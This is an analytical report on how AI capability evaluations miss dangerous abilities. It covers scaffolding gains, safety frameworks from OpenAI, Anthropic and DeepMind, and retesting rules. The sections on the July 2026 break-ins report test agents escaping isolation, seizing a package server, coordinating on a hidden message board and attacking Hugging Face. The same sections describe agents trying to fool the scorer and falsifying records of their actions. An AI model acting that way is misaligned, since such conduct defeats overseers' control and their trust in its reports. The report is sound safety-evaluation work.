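| Several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
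| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Teaching such a model to use tools would cost about 0.1% of that, or $50,000, for compute, plus labour, which they didn't estimate. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

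Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single figure. Each gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. For example, fine-tuning on human instructions and ratings had a gain of over 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Researchers also tend to publish the methods that worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is.

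Testers now routinely use step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolds, so these figures don't measure what current evaluations miss, because their baseline is a bare model from 2023. Current evaluations miss capabilities that depend on methods people invent after the test. Davidson and colleagues expected such methods to keep appearing, but couldn't say how the gains would combine or how they would change in larger models.

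One proposal is a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections at a capability level below the dangerous one. Suppose a model on its own would become dangerous at a certain amount of training compute, and methods developed later improve performance on the dangerous task as much as using five times the training compute would. A model trained with a fifth of the dangerous amount would then already need the protections.

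### GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects, mostly bug reports and requests for new features. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the issues with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. *UTBoost* (2025), a study that rechecked the benchmark's leaderboard, lists the same version of GPT-4 for both results, so the unchanged model went from solving 8 issues to solving 85.

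The early scaffold retrieved relevant code with a text search, and the model wrote a fix directly from the results. The same version of GPT-4 solved 18% with SWE-agent, which let it open and edit files step by step. *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among five agents. One chose a plan, and the others reproduced the bug, located the faulty code, edited it and checked the result.

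CodeR also uses software outside the model to rank the places where the bug might be, combining a text search with a record of which code ran when a test failed. In a trial on 104 issues, its top-ranked function was right about 16% of the time, compared with 12% for text search alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this software rather than from GPT-4, but anyone with access to GPT-4 could have used similar software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, considers the scaffold and the model's own ability equally important to results on a later version of the benchmark.

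The SWE-bench tests have since lost most of their credibility as measures of coding ability. When OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks in 2024, it discarded 68.3% of them, often because the hidden tests might reject correct fixes. It published 500 of the better tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks in the new set were flawed too, and that every frontier model it checked had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a third version, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

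These problems affect the comparison between scaffolds less than they affect the scores. Both scaffolds were tested on the same tasks, and GPT-4 had seen the same solutions in training whichever it used. When *UTBoost* added stricter tests to catch wrong fixes that the original tests had let through, the two scores fell only to 2.3% and 26.7%. A better scaffold might help a model use a fix it memorized, so memorization could still account for part of the gain. The case is good evidence that later scaffolds can greatly raise a fixed model's score, but it does not reliably show that GPT-4 could fix a quarter of real bugs.

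OpenAI concluded that developers should run evaluations before, during and even after training, because outsiders keep improving the scaffolds.

Exploiting bugs can be a dangerous capability, unlike fixing them, and a better scaffold also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting one class of software flaw from 5% to 71%. AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview can't show how much later elicitation adds to an unchanged model, because the second test used a newer checkpoint.

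### Break-ins during OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

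Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test, because many of them had impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

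The attack followed a series of smaller incidents. Most of them involved a server that the agents were supposed to use only for installing software packages:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May, in training | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, left notes there for one another, and used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | OpenAI's account begins here |
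| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server; in unrelated research, created a repository on Hugging Face with exposed credentials | Earlier attempts during training |
| 26 June to 5 July, in ExploitGym | Took administrator control of the package server | An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May |
| 8 to 13 July, in ExploitGym | Got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Responders had found the takeover of the package server on 5 July |
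| 19 July, in another evaluation | Agents from a different unreleased model regained administrator access and took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems | The takeover found on 5 July, but not yet OpenAI's link to the Hugging Face attack |

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The incident-response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

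### Missed capabilities and known ones

The July attack looks mostly like a capability already known to OpenAI being used against an unexpected target, although the scale was new. By 5 July, the company had direct evidence that agents in its tests could find an unknown flaw in real software and use it to take over a server. Much of what the agents did at Hugging Face the following week required the same kind of skill.

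The events of late June are closer to a miss. In terms of the three factors of sensitivity described earlier, the capability was present and the agents had shown it, but OpenAI was slow to count it. The ExploitGym score covers only the assigned task, so an agent could take over a server that wasn't part of its task and still score zero. In July, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, they mostly held back because they thought a grader would check how they had found the answer, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. In this evaluation, the logs were better evidence of what the agents could do than the scores were.

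There isn't enough information to tell whether the incidents in late May are evidence of a false negative, because OpenAI's description of the research model gives no earlier score on a cyber test. They would be if such a test had found the model weak at attacking real software, but not if it had found the model strong or if nobody had tested the model yet.

The 19 July episode is weaker evidence of that model's own ability, because the agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The agents might not have regained access without these.

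What agents can do as a group is a better candidate for a missed capability. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An evaluation that scores each agent separately would not measure what they can do together. But Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much the coordination helped, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main goal. OpenAI also knew that the research model could work in a group, because it had trained the model to collaborate with other agents, but it had not expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves.

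A model may be unwilling to do something it is able to do. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the system prompt and software of its products. A test of the product might have shown almost none of this behaviour, even though the agents still had the skill. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work, and some had far more reasoning time than its products allow. A test that gave agents less time would probably have revealed less.

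A developer that regularly searched its training transcripts for attempts to probe the surrounding systems might also have noticed the pattern before the scheduled capability test began. When OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from a training run behind the research model, it found that these attempts had become more common as training went on, although by then it knew what to look for.

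The most direct way to find out when the model acquired these abilities would be to test its saved checkpoints from May and June. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had shut the model down in July and moved its checkpoints to restricted storage, so the test would still be possible if OpenAI allowed it.

### Why known misses don't give a miss rate

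Dividing the number of such cases by the number of models that developers have tested would introduce what medicine calls verification bias. This bias arises when the result of the test under study affects which patients get the reference standard.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test detects 70 of them while wrongly flagging 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 160 patients who test positive but only one in ten of the 840 who test negative. Those 84 biopsies will find about 3 of the 30 missed cases. A researcher who used only the biopsied patients would calculate a sensitivity of 96% (70 of 73 known cases detected), when the true figure is 70%.

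AI evaluation has the same problem in a worse form. A positive result leads to more testing and stronger safeguards, while a negative one often leads to a release, after which the developer may have little reason to repeat the test. People then learn of a missed capability only if someone publishes a better method or the model does something conspicuous. The known misses are not a random sample, and there is no public count of the negative results they came from, so one known miss could be one out of ten negative results or one out of a thousand.

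The number of known misses also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Suppose two developers each have 20 negative results, five of which are false. The first retests all 20 models thoroughly and finds all five misses. The second retests four at random and finds one. The second developer appears to have missed a fifth as many capabilities, although its evaluations are no better. Judging developers by their number of public incidents would penalise the first for its thoroughness and could discourage others from looking.

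Dramatic cases are also more likely to become public. OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison used the worst and best scaffolds on the leaderboard, so it shows how large a gap can be rather than its typical size. The known cases therefore understate the number of misses and probably overstate their average size.

### Records that would allow a rate

To calculate how often evaluations miss capabilities, researchers would need a complete list of evaluations, including the negative ones. Each entry would have to give the checkpoint, the elicitation methods, the number of attempts, the budget and the cut-off that the developer set beforehand. They would then have to retest a random sample of the negatives with the strongest elicitation available.

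Suppose developers recorded 50 true positives and 200 negatives for some capability. They then retest 40 randomly chosen negatives with a stronger test and find the capability in 6, or 15%, which suggests about 30 false negatives among the 200. The original test's estimated sensitivity is therefore 50/(50 + 30) = 63%. With only 40 retests, the 95% interval for the share of false negatives runs from about 6% to 30%, so the sensitivity could be roughly 46% to 81%. It could be even lower, because the stronger test will miss some capabilities too.

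Developers could retest every model that scored just below the cut-off and a random tenth of the rest, instead of drawing a simple random sample. They would then count each miss in the second group ten times. This would focus retesting where misses are most likely without biasing the estimate, provided they record how they chose the sample.

Incidents need separate records so that investigators can distinguish missed capabilities from known ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and to examine whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether it can be traced to particular training runs. To identify a false negative, investigators would also need the model's earlier evaluation results.

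The review of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material they reviewed was from 7 July or later. The review didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so it can't show how many similar incidents there have been.

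Developers also have to store the records where agents can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts, and about 7% contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The cases they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

A higher score on a later retest can have two causes. If a checkpoint fails in January and passes in December with a new scaffold, the January testers may have done poor work, or better methods may not have been known yet. Developers could separate the two causes by retesting the same checkpoint twice, once with the best methods that existed in January and once with the newest ones. The first retest would measure what the testers could have found in January, and the difference between the two would measure how much the later methods added.

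## Company and legal rules on when to test

Developers' own rules mostly determine whether anyone retests a model after a negative result. In September 2023, companies began publishing policies on how they would evaluate models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy. Four more joined later, and twelve have published one. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these policies.

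### Five kinds of timing rule

A rule on timing has to name an event that triggers a test. Five kinds of trigger are common, and developers often combine them:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | Gains from larger training runs, including partway through a run | Gains from cheap fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds |
| A fixed interval | Methods that build up while the model stays the same | Anything that appears and does harm between two tests |
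| Before internal use | Dangers to the developer's own systems | Behaviour during training and testing |
| Before release | What the first users could do with the model | Harm inside the company, and methods invented later |
| After a material change | New tools, fine-tuning access, publication of the weights | Changes that nobody recognises as material |

If a new scaffold appears at a random moment, a developer that tests every three months will test the model with it six weeks later on average, and one that tests every six months will do so three months later. The medical screening formula assumes this random timing, which is more reasonable for outsiders' scaffolds than for the developer's own training stages, because outsiders don't schedule their work around the developer's tests.

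A test before release or internal use would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents broke in during an evaluation, and OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release.

### How a compute trigger misses a cheap gain

Suppose a developer retests whenever training compute has grown fourfold, and the last model it tested was trained with 100 units. Suppose also that a certain hacking skill becomes dangerous at the level a model without tools would reach with 300 units. The 100-unit model tested negative, and that result was correct.

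The developer then trains the model to use tools. This uses 0.1 units, matching the 0.1% of training compute that Davidson and colleagues estimated for Toolformer. If the training improves hacking as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, the model now hacks as well as one trained with 500 units, far above the dangerous level. But its total training compute is 100.1 units, and the rule doesn't require a test until 400. If the developer quadruples its compute once a year, the model could be in use for a year before the next test.

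Some policies count *effective* compute, which accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs. Under these policies, the fivefold gain would in principle trigger a test, but someone has to measure the gain first, and the obvious way to do that is to run the test. A rule that sets quarterly tests would require one within three months of the change. A rule that sets tests after material changes would require one immediately, if the developer counts tool training as material.

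A safety margin, or buffer, can also cover the gap if protections begin at a low enough alert level. If compute can grow fourfold between tests and other methods can add the equivalent of another fivefold, a model could improve by a factor of 4 × 5 = 20 before anyone checks. The alert level would have to be the performance expected from a twentieth of the dangerous amount of compute, or 15 units in this example. The 100-unit model would have set off the alert at its first test. The drawback is that every model between 15 and 300 units gets protections it may not need yet, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer a thin margin, with or without frequent tests.

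### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its main safety policy, ties testing to deployment and has no compute multiple. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. The examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
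- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning access or publication of the weights;
- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The last item is circular in the same way as effective compute, because a developer usually learns of an unexpected increase by testing for it. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. In the example above, extra safety measures would depend on whether someone at the company suspected tool training had made a large difference.

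OpenAI can also select a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk before release. For the higher Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI could therefore break this rule by testing late, even if it never released the model.

Under OpenAI's rules, testers should elicit capabilities from a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds in the hazardous fields, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. The aim is to approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model, so the effort depends on that attacker's access. If OpenAI will publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. For sandbagging, OpenAI would either find a method that overcomes it or use a cautious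 upper bound on what the model could have scored.

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve and commits to including this uncertainty in its assessments, but its framework sets no numerical margin. OpenAI also watches for better elicitation methods that would justify a new test. It doesn't specify how much better a method must be or how soon the new test must follow.

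A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California and EU law. It repeats the lower-bound principle and commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins". Its only example is that OpenAI has treated models as above a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, which protects well against an ambiguous result but poorly against a clear negative from weak elicitation, because nobody then doubts the result. OpenAI also has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A precise condition, such as a specific score on a named test, would work as a trigger for retesting.

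### The April 2025 change on fine-tuned models

The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was stricter about both timing and elicitation. It called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including tests of versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 version dropped the doubling rule and made fine-tuning depend on the access an attacker is expected to have.

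In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already examined the company's earlier promise to test task-specific versions of its models. He called the promise laudable and noted that no other company had made it, but he couldn't tell from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping it. One commenter, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled that colleagues had agreed to use weaker methods at first and fine-tuning eventually. Another objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people later build better scaffolds. Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

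When the new framework appeared, Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He also said he was happy overall to see the document updated, and that it had not been strictly required.

"Quietly" seems fair, since none of the twelve key changes OpenAI lists in an appendix mentions an end to the general requirement. The closest entry promises more detail on elicitation, with a range of techniques meant to approximate the high end of what attackers would do. The rest of the text suggests two possible reasons for the change. One is that elicitation should match access, so OpenAI need not test a fine-tuned model to account for attackers who can't fine-tune it. The other is the pace of releases. OpenAI writes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it releases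 models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them.

The point about reasoning is a good argument against using compute to trigger testing, since it implies that capability no longer follows compute closely. But it strengthens the case for testing fine-tuned versions, because testers have more reason to try fine-tuning if a little training can add a lot of capability.

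Matching elicitation to access is a better defence, and OpenAI acted on it four months later when it fine-tuned gpt-oss maliciously before publishing the weights. The principle has two weaknesses for closed models. First, someone could steal the weights and fine-tune them. Second, Che and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can help forecast what users might get from prompts that nobody has invented yet, and a developer that stops fine-tuning its closed models loses that forecast.

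OpenAI does rate the specialised versions it sells. On 5 November 2026 it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and attacking software weaknesses, and rated the model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. Adler is concerned about the versions that a developer or an attacker could make but that no product launch forces anyone to test.

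The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the 2025 text explained more clearly how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards give little detail about how sure OpenAI has to be.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Code

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to allow for progress in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version lengthened that interval to six months' worth of such progress. It required tests on models without safety training that had been given at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. To leave a margin, Anthropic was also to forecast informally whether further training and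 elicitation would change the results before the next full round of tests.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The early-warning tests were meant to trigger at some distance below the dangerous level. This trigger point corresponds to the alert level in the worked example, but the framework didn't give a number for it.

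Testing under these combined rules would have caught the gain in the example within one interval. Both companies have since revised their policies, and Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, so the multiples and intervals above apply only to the earlier versions. Anthropic's tests in 2026 have covered several snapshots and a helpful-only version of each major model, though sometimes with only automated tests.

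Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, final since July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must run light tests at trigger points that they define themselves, for instance by compute, time, stage of development or level of access, and complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. Elicitation should be state-of-the-art and match what realistic misusers could manage. The Code is unusually explicit that safety margins must cover both under-elicitation during the assessment and improvements in capability after it. Like the others, it lets companies decide how large the margin is.

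### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI graded the twelve published policies. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the criteria concern how often a company evaluates its models and how it allows for gains after training. Each score comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

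Total scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. In risk treatment, the part that covers continuous monitoring against thresholds, the median was 21% and the best-practice score was also 54%. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by adopting their competitors' practices.

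These scores measure written promises, and the SaferAI researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has promised. A firm that tests every week without promising to would score badly on frequency. The researchers also acknowledge that their criteria record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. The standard is also severe, because it compares AI companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards. So the study is better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how often companies run evaluations.

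Companies' policies now have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the SaferAI researchers say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised a test every three months and skipped one has clearly broken its promise. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to test after "significant" changes, so a developer worried about fines might prefer the vaguer rule, even though a fixed schedule is easier to check.

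### Rules since the attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The documents it has published since then move the first checkpoint earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls these early guidelines and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

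OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. During research, the company relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, and it trains frontier models without live internet access.

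A review between stages doesn't address a capability that appears during a stage. The package-server incidents of May and June 2026 all took place in what OpenAI would now call research, so the measures most likely to have made a difference are the new isolation and the requirement to document safety before continuing a training run. Both measures mainly contain models and check their behaviour. Neither document's timing rules set a schedule for retesting a released model when better scaffolds appear.

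Outsiders will also see models earlier. OpenAI has agreed to give four independent groups access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The planned work is on alignment and monitoring, so it may not directly reduce under-elicitation of dangerous capabilities. But an assessor with checkpoints could compare the version OpenAI tested with the version it released, which nobody outside the company could do in 2025.

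### Reporting results before and after safety measures

A rule about timing can also require two tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that developers report how capable a model is without safety measures and how it behaves with them. "Pre-mitigation" describes the model's condition and needn't mean an earlier date. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they never have a version without refusals and must build a helpful-only one to test.

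The argument is that each result has a different use, depending on the other:

| | Model refuses reliably | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | Probably safe now, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Perhaps safe behind an interface, if the weights are secure | Not safe to release in any form |

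A developer that reports only the finished model's refusals can't distinguish the top left cell from the bottom left one, and the two require opposite decisions about publishing the weights.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the method with four models. They estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

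| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary for their institute, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) apply cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. With these cut-offs, o1 and GPT-4o are equally capable, but only o1 looks fit for release behind an interface. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 refuse about equally often, but a theft of o1's weights would matter more.

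The experiment is more useful as an example of how to read such results than as a measurement of these models. With 39 requests, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 16 points, and the three lower rates are too close to distinguish. The researchers had access only to the finished products, with safety measures in place, so their capability scores are lower bounds. They also made the requests without jailbreaks, although they recommend that developers test how easily an attacker can get around the safeguards.

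Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports on models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that developers rarely gave results both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining how rarely it refused, and Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta tested Llama 3.1 for cybersecurity "without guardrails", but the model still refused some tasks. Outside evaluators could mostly test only the finished models. Bowen and colleagues therefore want government agencies to have access to the versions without mitigations, with confidential reporting where publication would be dangerous. They noted that the second draft of the EU Code would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations.

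### The case for testing the shipped system

A developer might reasonably object that nobody outside the company can use the helpful-only model. The public gets a system with filters, monitoring and its own instructions, and these can change behaviour greatly, as OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack showed. A helpful-only model may also be less capable than the product, since the anti-refusal training in the sandbagging audit lowered scores on most tasks.

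If a test is meant to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting, then one sound argument is enough. A developer could show that the shipped system reliably withholds dangerous help and do no further testing. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the system without its safeguards still helps with planning, because it shows how bad things would be if the safeguards failed. This is a convincing reason for a regulator, but a developer with a fixed budget has to weigh the extra test against other uses of the money.

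The extra work needed to test a second version of a model depends on the type of test. Running an automated question set again takes little work. An uplift trial that already has a control group and a group with the model would need 50% more participants to add a third group of equal size for the other version. Expert red-teaming would take roughly twice as much work.

The most serious objection is safety. A model without refusals is an attractive target for theft, and making one outside the usual training process creates another copy to guard. Bowen and colleagues think good security and restricted access can manage this risk. Their answer became harder to accept after agents that OpenAI was testing without some of its usual safeguards attacked Hugging Face. But the danger depends on what the model can use during the test. A helpful-only model that answers virology questions on an isolated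 machine can get out only if someone leaks or steals it, whereas one with a terminal and a flawed sandbox can do damage itself. A developer could still run the question sets on the unprotected version and run its agent tasks with fewer tools or much stronger isolation, though this would elicit somewhat less of the model's capability.

OpenAI's policy gives a reason not to rely only on tests of the shipped system. In its list of changes for 2025, OpenAI calls rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and says it will instead assess each safeguard and how well it works. A low score on the safeguarded model reflects both what the model can do and what the filters blocked during the test. Testing capability on a version without refusals and then attacking the safeguards measures the two separately, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues recommend.

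The importance of testing the shipped system depends on who controls it. If a developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, most misuse has to get past the safeguards, and testing them thoroughly may be the best use of a limited budget. Once the weights are public, any user can remove the refusals and leave out the filters, so people will run many versions besides the one the developer shipped.
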